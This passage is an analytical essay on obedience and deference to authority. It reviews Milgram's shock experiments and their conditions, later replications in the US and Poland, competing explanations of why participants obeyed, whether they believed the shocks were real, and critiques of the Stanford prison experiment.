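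In *Speech Style and Impression Formation in a Court Setting* (1978), Erickson and colleagues studied how these styles affect listeners. According to Körner and colleagues, the study found that speakers who use the powerful style seem more credible. They add that job applicants who use it are more likely to be hired. *The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (1987) studied only two of the features, hedges and hesitations. In a simulated trial, witnesses who rarely hedged or hesitated seemed the most authoritative and attractive, and the two features also affected how guilty listeners thought the defendant was.

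It is harder to say whether the listeners were wrong. A witness who says "I think it was blue" may be less sure than one who says "it was blue", and it makes sense to give an unsure witness less weight. But that would be a mistake if she hedges because she is nervous in court or used to deferring to others. Experiments that put the same testimony into two styles can't settle this, because the researchers add the hedges themselves, so the hedges don't reflect how well a witness remembers. Researchers would have to record real witnesses to an event and check whether those who hedge more are less accurate.

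Hedging is also an unreliable sign of rank. Körner and colleagues found that people who feel less powerful tend to use more tentative words, but how powerful people feel can differ from the rank they hold, and confident people hedge too. A low-ranking witness who hedges may lose credibility both for her position and for her style.

Most research on powerless speech has measured what listeners think of the speaker, and there is less evidence on whether they believe the claim. *The Effects of Powerful and Powerless Speech Styles and Speaker Expertise* compares speakers at three levels of expertise and reports that the effect of hesitations on listeners' attitudes depended on the level. Saying "um" may therefore affect how listeners respond to a professor and a student to different degrees.

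Research on message design also gives a general reason to expect small effects on belief. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* re-analyses meta-analyses of experiments that compared two versions of a message, from a literature search that ran to November 2019. It calculates the average effect and the range in which a new experiment's result is likely to fall. It finds that the choice of version usually matters little, and that its effect is hard to predict even when researchers specify the conditions. The analysis doesn't cover speakers' rank, but speech style is partly a feature of the message.

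### Authority is different from a majority

Writers on authority often cite Asch's experiments on conformity (1956), sometimes alongside Stanley Milgram's on obedience. Asch asked students to say aloud which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. The other members of the group were working for him, and on certain trials they all gave the same wrong answer. The students gave the group's wrong answer on about a third of those trials, though people who judged the lines alone almost never made a mistake.

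The group members in this experiment appeared to be fellow students with no higher rank or special knowledge of lines, and they all agreed with one another. The experiment is therefore evidence that people yield to a unanimous majority, but it doesn't show whether they would yield to one person of high status.

The number of people who agree can also justify deference, even when no one outranks anyone else. Suppose an expert is right 80 per cent of the time, or odds of 4 to 1, and each novice is right 60 per cent of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If the novices make their mistakes independently, their odds multiply when they agree. Three novices who agree have combined odds of about 3.4 to 1, slightly less than the expert's. Four have odds of about 5.1 to 1, so if all four disagree with the expert, the expert is more likely to be wrong than right.

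If three of the four novices copied the first, the listener should count all four as one person. This copying often happens when a senior person speaks first. Suppose the principal backs a plan at a staff meeting and four teachers then agree. The sixth person to speak faces both an authority and a majority, but the four teachers may not have judged the plan for themselves. To find out whether the authority or the majority makes the sixth person yield, researchers would have to change the first speaker's rank while keeping the number of people who agree the same.

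## How often do people carry out a harmful instruction from an authority?

In the early 1960s Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, tested how far people would go when an authority told them to hurt someone. He ran 23 versions of the experiment, and researchers still use shortened forms of it.

### Milgram's procedure

For the famous version of his experiment, reported in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from the New Haven area through a newspaper advertisement and letters. They included postal clerks, teachers, salesmen, engineers and labourers, and they thought they were joining a study of memory and learning. Each man received $4.50 for turning up, whatever happened afterwards.

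At the laboratory, the participant met two men. A 31-year-old biology teacher, stern and in a grey technician's coat, played the experimenter. A mild-mannered 47-year-old accountant, whom Milgram had trained for the part, posed as a fellow volunteer. The experimenter said he was studying how punishment affects learning, and the participant and the accountant drew slips from a hat to decide who would teach and who would learn. Both slips said "Teacher", so the participant always became the teacher and the accountant the learner.

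In the next room, the participant saw the learner strapped into a chair with an electrode on his wrist. The experimenter said that the shocks could be extremely painful but would cause no permanent tissue damage. He then seated the participant at a shock generator with 30 switches, which rose from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. Labels above the switches ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". The generator was fake, but it gave the participant one real 45-volt sample shock to make it convincing.

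The participant read out pairs of words and then tested the learner's memory of them. After each wrong answer he had to announce the voltage and give a shock, moving up one switch each time. The learner followed a script with about three wrong answers for every right one.

In this version the learner made no sound until the 300-volt shock, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. The experimenter told the participant to treat silence as a wrong answer. The learner pounded again at 315 volts and then made no further sound. Many summaries, including Uzelac and Yang's in *Obedience to Authority*, add that at 150 volts he demanded to be let out, but that happened in other versions of the experiment.

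If the participant hesitated, the experimenter used up to four prods, always in the same order. He began with "Please continue" or "Please go on". If that failed, he said that the experiment required the participant to continue, then that continuing was "absolutely essential", and finally that the participant had no choice. If the participant objected that the learner wanted to stop, the experimenter answered that the participant must go on whether the learner liked it or not. The session ended when the participant still refused after the fourth prod or gave the 450-volt shock. The obedience rate is the share of participants who gave the 450-volt shock.

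Milgram had asked 14 Yale psychology students to predict the result. On average they expected 1.2 per cent of people to go to the end, and the most pessimistic student expected 3 per cent. Of the 40 men, 26 (65 per cent) did. Nobody stopped before 300 volts. Five men refused to go further after the first pounding, four after the second, and another five between 330 and 375 volts. Everyone who went beyond 375 volts continued to the end.

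Many of the men sweated, trembled and stuttered as they gave the shocks, and 14 laughed nervously. Most told Milgram afterwards that the last shocks had been extremely painful for the learner, though researchers still dispute how many participants really believed this and why they carried on.

With only 40 participants, the true rate for men like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 78 per cent. The result also isn't an estimate of how often people obey harmful instructions in general. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) cites archival research suggesting that Milgram adjusted the procedure in advance until it produced a lot of compliance. The experiment does show that an authority can get many ordinary people to carry out a harmful instruction even when, in Emerson's terms, they hardly depend on him. The participants' money was already theirs, and the experimenter could not punish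 them.

### How much the situation changes the rate

The rate of obedience varied enormously between versions of Milgram's experiment, though psychologists often discuss the 65 per cent as if it were his only result. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of the 23 conditions. It left out two in which the experimenter wanted the shocks to stop, because obeying him there meant not reaching 450 volts. Of the 740 participants in the other 21, 323 (43.6 per cent) went to the end.

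The table lists six of the conditions. In the baseline, the learner sat in another room, as in the 1963 experiment, but this time cried out and asked to be released.

| Condition | What happened | Reached 450 volts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-trigger position | The participant read the words while someone else gave the shocks | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| Voice feedback (baseline) | The participant gave the shocks and heard the learner protest | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
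| Touch | The participant held the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| No experimenter | The experimenter left and told the participant to carry on alone | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Group pressure to disobey | Two other teachers, both actors, refused to continue | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Carte blanche | The participant chose the level of each shock | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

The last row rules out the explanation that participants in the other rows gave the strongest shock because they enjoyed hurting the learner or did not mind it. Only one in 40 chose that shock when the choice was theirs, so most people needed an instruction to give it.

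The overall figure of 43.6 per cent has little meaning by itself, because it depends on which conditions Milgram happened to run. If he had repeated the carte blanche condition ten times, it would be much lower. The differences between conditions are more informative, and Haslam and colleagues used a statistical model to find which features of the situation accounted for them. Eight did:

- whether the experimenter told the participant to raise the shocks or left the level open
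- whether the experimenter's instructions were consistent (with two experimenters who disagreed, only 4 of 20 participants went to the end)
- whether the person giving directions was a researcher or seemed to be another participant
- whether other teachers refused
- whether the participant gave the shocks directly
- how close the learner was
- whether the learner was a stranger or a friend or relative (3 of 20 went to the end with someone they knew)
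- whether the experimenter stayed in the room

The model estimates how much each feature multiplies the odds of reaching 450 volts. In the baseline condition the odds were 25 to 15, or about 1.67, which is a rate of 62.5 per cent. Leaving the shock level open multiplied the odds by about 0.06, which would cut the rate to about 9 per cent. The rate would fall to about 12 per cent if the other teachers refused, and to about 35 per cent if the experimenter was absent. Having someone else press the switch multiplied the odds by about 9, which would raise the rate to about 94 per cent.

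These figures are less exact than they look. Four of the eight features, including refusal by other teachers and the use of a friend as the learner, varied in only one condition each. The model can't separate the effect of such a feature from anything else unusual about that condition. Milgram also ran the conditions one after another over ten months, with 20 or 40 people in each.

The result for rank is the hardest to interpret. According to the model, people obeyed a peer more than a researcher once the other features were taken into account. In two conditions, the experimenter left the room and an actor posing as another participant proposed the shock levels. When the experimenter had put the actor in charge, 11 of 20 participants went to 450 volts, compared with 4 of 20 when the actor had no such authority and the participant was free to decide.

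Haslam and colleagues warn that this finding may be unreliable, perhaps because of how they classified the conditions. They grouped both with the conditions in which the experimenter was absent, where obedience was usually low. A rate of 55 per cent is surprisingly high for that group, so in their model the peer appears to have raised obedience. But in the other conditions in the group, the participant was alone once the experimenter left. In these two, somebody was still in the room telling him what to do, and in the 55 per cent condition that person's authority came from the experimenter.

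The two conditions that the synthesis left out are better evidence that it matters who gives the order. In one, the learner urged the participant to continue while the experimenter told him to stop. In the other, the experimenter took the learner's place in the chair, and the learner, an ordinary man, ran the session. None of the 40 participants in these two conditions went to 450 volts. They evidently gave an ordinary man's wish to continue little weight against the scientist's wishes.

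The prestige of the place seems to matter much less than textbooks suggest. Milgram repeated the experiment in a dingy office in Bridgeport, an industrial city, with no visible link to Yale, and 19 of 40 people went to the end. He ran the comparable procedure at Yale twice, with different actors as experimenter and learner, and 26 of 40 participants obeyed with one pair and 20 of 40 with the other. Bridgeport's result was close to the lower of these, and the model showed no effect of the setting. Writers usually compare Bridgeport with a higher rate at Yale, which is why they conclude that the university's name made people obey.

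Milgram's conditions also help to separate the influence of an authority from that of a majority. In one condition, group choice, the experimenter didn't order higher shocks, but two actors playing fellow teachers always proposed them. Only 7 of 40 participants went along with the actors to 450 volts, compared with 25 of 40 who reached that level on the experimenter's instruction with no group present. When two fellow teachers refused to continue, nearly all participants disobeyed the experimenter too. A majority was therefore much more effective at getting people to disobey an order than at getting them to raise the shocks without one. Part of the difference may come from the rules of group choice. The lowest of the three proposals decided the shock, so a participant could protect the learner by naming a low number, without defying anyone.

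### The demand at 150 volts

*Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Packer, 2008) combined eight of Milgram's experiments and found that in every one, people were most likely to stop at 150 volts. In the versions where the learner spoke, this was when he first asked to be released. The obedience rate doesn't show this pattern because it only counts how many people stopped.

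In the experiments with lower obedience, more people stopped at 150 volts, and no other voltage showed this relationship. The learner's cries of pain grew worse as the shocks increased, but refusals did not increase with them. Packer concludes that the people who stopped were responding to the learner's right to leave, which they thought overrode the experimenter's orders, more than to his suffering.

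The 1963 experiment fits this interpretation, although the learner never spoke in it. He first objected at 300 volts, by pounding on the wall, and the refusals began there. Nine of the 14 men who disobeyed stopped right after one of the two poundings. In this experiment, 26 of 40 people went to the end, compared with 25 of 40 in the baseline. This suggests that the spoken demand affected when people stopped more than how many stopped.

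But we cannot tell what people were thinking from when they stopped. At 150 volts, the learner first said clearly that he wanted to stop, and his demand may have mattered because it was new. By the time he repeated it, the people who had continued had already decided how to respond.

Whatever the reason, the pattern gave researchers a way round an ethical problem. No ethics committee today would let them cause the distress that Milgram's participants suffered, most of which came at the higher voltages. If the main decision comes at 150 volts, researchers can stop the experiment there and still learn something about who would have continued.

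### Replications that stop early

Jerry Burger of Santa Clara University published the best-known replication of this kind in 2009. He copied the version in which the learner mentions a heart problem, down to the words in the memory test and the experimenter's coat (Burger, 2007, *Replicating Milgram*). After the 150-volt shock, the learner demanded to be released, and Burger ended the session once it was clear whether the participant would go on. In Milgram's data, 79 per cent of those who continued past this point went on to 450 volts.

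Burger also took precautions. He excluded about 30 per cent of volunteers after a telephone interview about their health and past traumas, and clinical psychologists then excluded more than 38 per cent of those they interviewed, leaving at most about 43 per cent of the original volunteers. He told participants at least three times that they could leave and keep their $50, and he reduced the sample shock to 15 volts. A clinical psychologist played the experimenter and was instructed to stop at any sign of excessive stress.

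Uzelac and Yang report that 70 per cent of Burger's participants were willing to continue, compared with 82.5 per cent in Milgram's version. The difference could be due to chance. It may also reflect Burger's precautions, since people told three times that they may leave should find it easier to leave. His screening could have pushed the rate either way, because it removed people who might have been too distressed to continue, but perhaps also some who would have been too anxious to refuse.

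Some of Burger's participants saw another teacher refuse before their own turn, but they were just as willing to continue as those who hadn't. In Milgram's experiment, seeing others refuse had reduced obedience to 10 per cent. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Milgram's participants saw two people refuse, while Burger's saw only one and had only until 150 volts to follow the example.

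Most of the later experiments come from Tomasz Grzyb, Dariusz Doliński and their colleagues in Poland. About 700 people took part in their studies over nearly a decade, Grzyb told Holistic News in *The Power of Situation, or Why We Yield to Authority*. He said the aim was to find something that would make people obey less, but the researchers have mostly failed to do so.

*Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?* (Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues, 2017) was the earliest of these studies to attract wide attention. It tested 40 men and 40 women, according to a press release from SPSP, a society of social psychologists. Ninety per cent complied fully. Participants were about three times as likely to withdraw when the learner was a woman, but only eight withdrew in total, roughly six against two, which is too few to show a real difference.

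In *Doubting the power of prestige* (2025), Grzyb and colleagues returned to the question Milgram raised in Bridgeport. They varied where the experiment took place and what participants thought it was for. Neither made a significant difference, according to FORRT's *Replicating Milgram*, a record of replications. People obeyed just as much when they thought the study was a commercial marketing test as when they thought it was scientific research. This agrees with the 2014 synthesis, and together they make it doubtful that people obey mainly because of a university's prestige.

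*Authority Knows No Gender* (Grzyb, Doliński and Cantarero, 2025) compared obedience to a male and a female psychology professor, with 40 participants each. Of these, 88 per cent complied fully with the woman and 90 per cent with the man, a difference of one person. By a rough calculation, the true rate could be as much as 16 percentage points higher for the man or 11 points higher for the woman, so the experiment rules out only a large effect.

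The researchers also asked 793 people online to imagine being in the experiment, and the professor's gender again made no difference. Petrova (2026), in *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication*, reports that people with more sexist attitudes said they would obey more, whichever professor they imagined. Imagined obedience is a poor guide to actual rates, as the Yale students' prediction of 1.2 per cent showed, though it may be a better guide to differences between groups. The researchers suggest that the title of professor outweighs gender. This is possible, but both professors had the title, so the study could not test its effect.

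Two other Polish experiments also failed to clearly reduce obedience. In *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim* (Grzyb and Doliński, 2017), some participants expected to swap places with the learner afterwards, which gave them reason to fear revenge, but they obeyed just as much as the others. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Doliński, 2025), half the participants first spent about eight minutes helping the learner memorise the material. Of these, 77.5 per cent gave every shock, compared with 90 per cent of those who only tested him.

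Grzyb and Dolinski take this as a sign of a real difference, but 9 refusals against 4 could easily be due to chance. Their better evidence is that the experimenter had to prod participants more often when they had taught the learner, a small but statistically significant difference. Teaching someone may therefore make people more reluctant to hurt him, but not enough to stop most of them.

The experimenter's distance seems to matter. Medical Xpress (2024) describes a Polish experiment with 160 people in four conditions, which varied where the participant, the experimenter and the learner were. People obeyed more when they were physically close to the authority, as Milgram's participants had. Contact with the learner also seems to matter. Uzelac and Yang describe a 2006 virtual reality study in which people gave shocks to a computer-generated woman, and complied more when they communicated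 with her only by text than when they could see and hear her.

### Why these rates cannot be set beside the 65 per cent

The Polish study and the 1963 study count different things as obedience, so the 90 per cent rate in Poland doesn't show that people have become more obedient since 1963.

| Study | Who counts as obedient | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Milgram, 1963 | Those who gave the 450-volt shock | 65% |
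| Milgram, version that Burger copied | Those who continued past 150 volts after the learner's demand | 82.5% |
| Burger | Those willing to continue past 150 volts after the learner's demand | 70% |
| Grzyb and Dolinski, participants who only tested the learner | Those who pressed the 150-volt switch, with no demand from the learner | 90% |
| Grzyb and colleagues, female and male professor | Those who pressed the tenth switch | 88% and 90% |

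All 40 men in Milgram's 1963 study gave the 150-volt shock, so his rate by the measure in the last two rows was 100 per cent. The Polish participants were slightly less obedient at the same voltage, but even this comparison is unfair, because Milgram's learner was silent at that stage while the Polish learner was crying out in pain.

To compare Burger's result with the 65 per cent, we have to estimate how many of his participants would have gone to the end:

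P(reaches 450) = P(continues past 150) × P(reaches 450, given that the person continued past 150)

In the version of Milgram's experiment that Burger copied, 33 of the 40 participants continued past 150 volts, and 26 of those 33 (79 per cent) went to the end, or 65 per cent of all participants. If the 70 per cent of Burger's participants who were willing to continue past 150 volts had gone to the end at the same rate, about 55 per cent of all his participants would have done so. But the 79 per cent comes from only 33 people, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62 to 89 per cent. That puts the estimate for Burger's participants between about 43 and 62 per cent, even before allowing for uncertainty in the 70 per cent.

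The estimate also assumes that people today would react to the higher voltages as people did in the early 1960s. *Milgram's "Obedience to Authority" Replicates* quotes Burger acknowledging that only a full replication could settle this. He thinks most of his participants would have continued, because in experiments on gradually increasing requests, people who agree to one step tend to agree to the next. This is a reasonable argument for a high rate, but not for any particular number.

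The Polish results need a larger adjustment. Grzyb and Dolinski copied Burger's shortened procedure but removed the learner's demand to be released, to spare participants further stress. Their experiment therefore ended just before the point where Packer found people were most likely to refuse. A participant who would have stopped when the learner asked to be let out counts as fully obedient in this study, but would have counted as disobedient in Burger's.

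We could use Milgram's figures to estimate how many of the Polish participants would have gone to the end. If we assume that nearly all his participants pressed the 150-volt switch, about 65 per cent of them went to the end in the version that Burger copied. Applying this to the Polish participants gives 0.90 × 0.65, or a little under 60 per cent. But this estimate relies mostly on data from Americans in the early 1960s, so it can hardly show whether Poles today are more or less obedient than those Americans were.

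Stopping so early also makes it harder to find out what reduces obedience. If only 4 of 40 people refuse in the ordinary condition, a change to the procedure would have to nearly triple refusals, to 11, for an experiment of this size to find a statistically significant difference. Several of the Polish experiments that found "no difference" may have missed modest effects because they were too small, or missed effects that would appear only after the learner asks to leave.

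Comparisons within a study are much safer than comparisons between studies, because every participant faces the same stopping rule. Alan Elms, who assisted Milgram in 1961, said in Medical Xpress' *Replicating Milgram* (2008) that researchers cannot directly compare absolute levels of obedience at 150 and 450 volts, but can use the shorter, 150-volt procedure to study how the situation affects obedience.

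Researchers can also do without Milgram's scale. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (Caspar, 2021), volunteers take turns giving and receiving shocks. The shocks are real but only mildly painful, so the study needs no fake generator or actor. The experimenter orders a shock on each trial, and each person makes many separate decisions, which lets researchers measure how often someone disobeys instead of only whether and when they quit. However, the harm is small and both people have agreed to it, which makes the order much easier to justify than one to shock a man who has demanded to be let out.

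## Why do people obey, and how sound is the evidence?

Many of Milgram's participants sweated and trembled while they gave the shocks, so they probably cared about the learner. Milgram argued that they obeyed because they had handed responsibility to the experimenter. In his view, people normally feel responsible for what they do, but when they accept someone's authority they can enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of that person's wishes. A participant in this state may hate giving the shocks but feels that the experimenter is responsible for them.

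The main rival explanation comes from the psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher, who call it engaged followership. (Nick Haslam, who led the 2014 synthesis of Milgram's conditions, is a different person.) They argue that participants carried on because they identified with science and saw the experimenter as its representative. In this account, participants kept judging their own actions and gave the shocks because they thought the research was worthwhile.

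Most of Milgram's results fit both explanations. For example, obedience fell when the experimenter left the room and gave his instructions by telephone. Milgram could say that an absent authority has less hold over people, while Haslam and Reicher could say that participants identified less with an experimenter they could not see. Ratings of how strongly each version of the experiment encouraged people to identify with the experimenter do predict how many participants continued to the end. But the raters may have judged this partly by imagining whether they would obey, in which case their ratings are weak evidence of why participants obeyed.

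If Milgram is right, people who obey should feel less responsible than people who refuse. Burger, Girgis and Manning (2011) found this in comments by participants in Burger's replication, though people may also deny responsibility afterwards to excuse what they have done. If Haslam and Reicher are right, people should obey less when the purpose is less worthy. The Polish experiment described earlier found no difference in obedience between scientific research and a marketing test, but it ended before the learner asked to be released, which is when participants would most need a good reason to continue.

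Milgram didn't think the agentic state explained everything. As Russell (2024) describes in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies*, he also wrote about "binding factors", which make it hard to leave, and about features that reduce the strain of hurting someone. The payment made participants feel they had a contract to fulfil, each shock was only slightly stronger than the last, and pressing a switch is much easier than hitting a man.

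Milgram learned how much such details matter from his pilot studies. In the first, in November 1960, participants could see the learner through a translucent screen, and some looked away before giving the next shock. Milgram replaced the screen with a wall. In a later pilot, where participants could neither see nor hear the learner, almost everyone continued to the last shock. Milgram wanted some people to refuse so that he could compare conditions, and he therefore had the learner pound on the wall. These changes altered behaviour a great deal, though the experimenter's authority and the scientific purpose stayed much the same.

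### Do people follow orders?

Milgram's four prods also help to compare the explanations, because only the last, "You have no other choice, you must go on", is clearly an order. It was also the least successful. Haslam, Reicher and Birney report in *Nothing by mere authority* that in Burger's replications 64 per cent of participants continued after the first prod, 46 after the second, 10 after the third and none after the fourth. One of Milgram's own participants replied to the fourth prod that he might have no choice in Russia, "but not in America", and they add that Milgram's archive contains no evidence of anyone giving way to it.

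These figures are weaker evidence against the agentic state than they seem, because participants heard the fourth prod only after resisting the other three. If 100 people had received the first prod, 36 would have resisted it, about 19 of those would have resisted the second as well, and about 17 of those the third. These 17 would have been the most determined of the 100, and they might have refused whatever the experimenter said next.

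Haslam, Reicher and Birney therefore ran an online experiment in which 100 volunteers each received only one of the prods, with 25 people per prod. They asked the volunteers to describe 30 pictures of groups of people, choosing from a list of insulting words each time. The first picture showed members of the Ku Klux Klan, and the groups became steadily more pleasant, ending with a family out for a walk. This made the task harder to justify as it went on, as Milgram's was. After each picture, the volunteers saw their prod and chose whether to continue or stop.

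| Prod | What judges most often took it to be | Average number of pictures reached | Reached the last picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please continue" | A request (88%) | 21.7 | 24% |
| "The experiment requires that you continue" | A reference to science (44%) | 26.9 | 64% |
| "It is absolutely essential that you continue" | An order (36%), just ahead of a reference to science (32%) | 23.0 | 56% |
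| "You have no other choice, you must continue" | An order (76%) | 19.5 | 44% |

People who saw the reference to science went further than those who saw the order, as engaged followership predicts. They were also more likely to fill in a questionnaire afterwards (88 per cent against 52 per cent). But the evidence that orders put people off is weaker than the researchers suggest. The difference in how many reached the last picture, 16 people against 11, could easily be due to chance. More people finished after the order than after the polite request, though that could also be due to chance.

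It is also unclear whether science motivated people. The more often judges classified one of the four prods as a reference to science, the more often they also classified it as a justification, and the correlation was perfect. The experiment therefore can't show whether people responded to science in particular or would have accepted any reason to go on. Afterwards, people who saw the reference to science did not identify with science more strongly than the others, although only 68 people answered those questions. Nobody was hurt in the experiment, and no learner asked participants to stop.

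A defender of Milgram could add that the fourth prod is an odd test of obedience. The experimenter used it only after losing control of the participant, and telling people that they have no choice may remind them that they do. People may also follow instructions even if they resist direct orders. Participants had accepted an instruction to raise the shock after every wrong answer, and when Milgram let them choose the level, only one in 40 went to 450 volts.

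Burger and his colleagues draw a different conclusion from the failure of the fourth prod. According to The Psychologist, they think Milgram's results show less about obedience than about how readily people act out of character in certain situations, whether or not anyone gives orders. This fits the pilot studies well, but it doesn't explain why participants almost never used the strongest shock without an instruction.

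### What the recordings reveal

The recordings show that the experimenter often departed from the procedure Milgram published. Russell summarises archival research by Stephen Gibson and Gina Perry, who found that the experimenter repeated, reworded and skipped prods, or used them out of order. Gibson also identified five prods that Milgram never reported. In one session, the experimenter tried to reassure a worried participant by leaving the room, supposedly to ask the learner whether he was willing to continue.

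Perry found that the experimenter kept to the script more closely in the early conditions. Near the end of the project, in the only condition with women as participants, he told one woman 26 times to continue. This makes it hard to compare women with men. Of the 40 women, 26 went to 450 volts, as did 26 of the 40 men in the equivalent condition, but if the experimenter pushed the women harder, they may have been less willing to obey than the men were.

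Russell defends the basic finding because other researchers have repeated the experiment many times and usually found high rates of obedience. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that Milgram's result was a fluke, but it gives less support to exact comparisons between his conditions. It also doesn't change what the experimenter's persistence suggests about motives, since someone who has to be told 26 times to continue is neither a willing partner in research nor a passive instrument.

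According to PsyPost, Matthew Hollander studied 117 recordings and found that participants resisted verbally whether they eventually obeyed or refused. One method he identified is "Letting the Learner Decide", in which the participant says that the learner's wishes should decide whether to go on. This method was weak in the session in which the experimenter left the room, because the participant could not hear what the learner said and the experimenter could return with any answer he liked.

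The obedience rate doesn't reflect any of this resistance. A participant who objected for half an hour and then gave the last shock counts as obedient, just like one who never complained. As far as they knew, both did the same thing to the learner, but any explanation of obedience has to account for both.

Hollander and Jason Turowetz also studied 91 interviews held immediately after the sessions. The Psychologist reports that 72 per cent of the people who had obeyed said the learner was not really being harmed, which was the most common explanation. Just under 60 per cent said they had been following instructions, which gives Milgram some support. Engaged followership predicts that they would say they had acted for the sake of science, but they tended not to.

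But people's explanations of their own behaviour do not always give the real causes. In *Just following orders?*, Gibson, Blenkinsopp and colleagues examined recorded interviews and treated talk of obedience as rhetoric. A man who has just given 450 volts has good reason to say "you told me to", even if that was not why he did it. He may also have cared about the research without thinking to mention it.

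*Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes a more recent analysis of what participants did rather than what they said about it. David Kaposi and David Sumeghy examined 136 recordings from four conditions close to the baseline. For each shock, a participant was supposed to read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. None of the obedient participants did all of this every time. The most common violation in their sessions was reading the next question while the learner was screaming and could not have heard it.

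Neither explanation easily accounts for participants' violations of the instructions. Someone who has become the experimenter's instrument should follow all the instructions, and so should someone who wants the research to succeed. Kaposi and Sumeghy suggest that the experimenter, who rarely corrected the violations, created a situation in which participants felt trapped. But fear or stress could also make a person careless about a task they believe in.

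Kaposi and Sumeghy also found that obedient participants broke the rules on 48.4 per cent of shocks, compared with 30.6 per cent for those who later refused. This gap may be due to when participants stopped, rather than a difference in how the two groups behaved. Violations were rare at first and became much more common once the learner began to protest loudly, and people who refused left before much of this period.

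Suppose everyone breaks the rules on 20 per cent of the first ten shocks and 60 per cent of the rest. A person who gives all 30 shocks will break them on about 47 per cent of shocks overall, and one who stops after twelve will break them on about 27 per cent. A fair comparison would match those who finish and those who stop at the same voltage.

### Did participants believe the shocks were real?

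If participants thought the learner was acting, they didn't believe they were carrying out a harmful instruction. Orne and Holland (1968) made an early version of this objection in *On the Ecological Validity of Laboratory Deceptions*, arguing that people could safely assume a researcher would not let anyone come to serious harm, whatever they heard through the wall. One obedient participant likewise told Milgram that the researchers would not cause themselves trouble by injuring someone.

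Milgram answered with a questionnaire he had sent to participants after the experiments. He published the results in his book *Obedience to Authority* (1974). The last column of the table below combines those results with the share of respondents who refused to go on, about 56 per cent across all conditions.

| What participants said they had believed | Those who refused | Those who obeyed | Obedience rate in this group |
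|---|---|---|---|
| The shocks were definitely painful | 62.5% | 47.9% | 37% |
| They probably were | 22.6% | 25.9% | 47% |
| Not sure | 6.0% | 6.2% | 45% |
| They probably were not | 7.6% | 16.2% | 62% |
| They were definitely not | 1.3% | 3.8% | 69% |

Milgram stressed that about 80 per cent of all participants thought the shocks were definitely or probably real. According to Gizmodo, Perry puts the share who believed at about half. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because about 56 per cent said they fully believed and another 24 per cent believed with some doubts.

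Perry and three colleagues re-examined 656 of the questionnaires. According to Spiked's *The Nazis were not 'just following orders'* (2020), Perry said that people who believed the shocks were real were two and a half times more likely to defy the experimenter. This is probably a ratio of odds, so reading it as a ratio of probabilities exaggerates the difference. In Milgram's table, about 60 per cent of people who thought the shocks were definitely or probably real refused, compared with about 36 per cent of those who thought they were probably or definitely fake. The first group's odds of refusing were about 2.6 times as high, but its probability of refusing was only about 1.6 times as high.

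The link could also appear only because the data combine different conditions. People who sat beside the learner may have been both more convinced and more likely to refuse, without one causing the other. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2019) largely answers this objection with an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, who compared people within each condition. In 18 of the 23 conditions, those who fully believed the shocks were real gave weaker shocks on average than those who did not. If belief made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about one time in a hundred.

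People who had doubts were probably more likely to obey, but doubt can't explain most of the obedience. Among people who said they had fully believed, 37 per cent still went to the end, compared with 44 per cent of all respondents.

The true effect of doubt may be smaller still, because participants answered the questionnaire after they knew what they had done. People who obeyed could feel better by remembering doubts they never had, and people who refused could feel braver by forgetting theirs. Both errors would make the link between doubt and obedience look stronger than it was.

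Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024), in *True believers*, reject disbelief as a general explanation, partly because it doesn't fit well with participants' behaviour and reports. In their Scientific American article, *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, they ask why people would have been so upset if they knew the shocks were fake. They also say that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief. That overstates the similarity, since 47.9 per cent of obedient participants fully believed the shocks were real, compared with 62.5 per cent of disobedient ones. The gap is smaller (74 against 85 per cent) if we include those who probably believed.

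Distress doesn't prove that people fully believed the learner was being harmed, either. The psychologist Don Mixon, quoted in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience to Authority "Relationship" Condition*, thought people were upset because they couldn't be certain, since they heard a man in agony but assumed the expert in charge would not let him come to harm. Many who said afterwards that the learner was not really being harmed may have meant that the expert would keep him safe, not that he was acting.

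Russell and a colleague, Gregory, argue that the experiment works even if participants are unsure whether the shocks are real. A participant who is 90 per cent sure that the shocks are fake is still taking a one in ten chance of seriously hurting someone. In the condition where people brought a friend or relative, one man said he did not believe the shocks were real. When the experimenter asked why he didn't continue, he still refused, saying that he couldn't take that chance.

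On this argument, the obedience rate measures how many people would put a stranger at risk on an authority's instructions, which is less shocking than knowingly torturing him but still serious. Trust in the experimenter is then part of the explanation, since participants who relied on his assurances gave them more weight than the screams from the next room. This kind of trust is compatible with both the agentic state and engaged followership, but it is not a large part of either explanation.

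### The Stanford prison experiment

People often cite Philip Zimbardo's 1971 prison experiment alongside Milgram's work, as evidence that a powerful role can make ordinary people cruel without orders. Zimbardo set up a mock prison in a basement at Stanford University and randomly assigned students to be guards or prisoners. There were twelve of each, according to Forskningsetikk's *Are we not evil after all?* (2021). He had planned to run the experiment for two weeks but stopped it after six days because guards were humiliating the prisoners, several of whom had become very distressed.

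Thibault Le Texier (2019), in *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment*, searched the archives and interviewed 15 participants. He found that the guards had received precise instructions about how to treat the prisoners, and that much of the design came from a mock prison that Zimbardo's students had run three months earlier. Nobody had told the guards that they were subjects too. They could therefore have thought they were helping the researchers by being harsh, which would make the study more like Milgram's than a test of how a role alone affects behavior.

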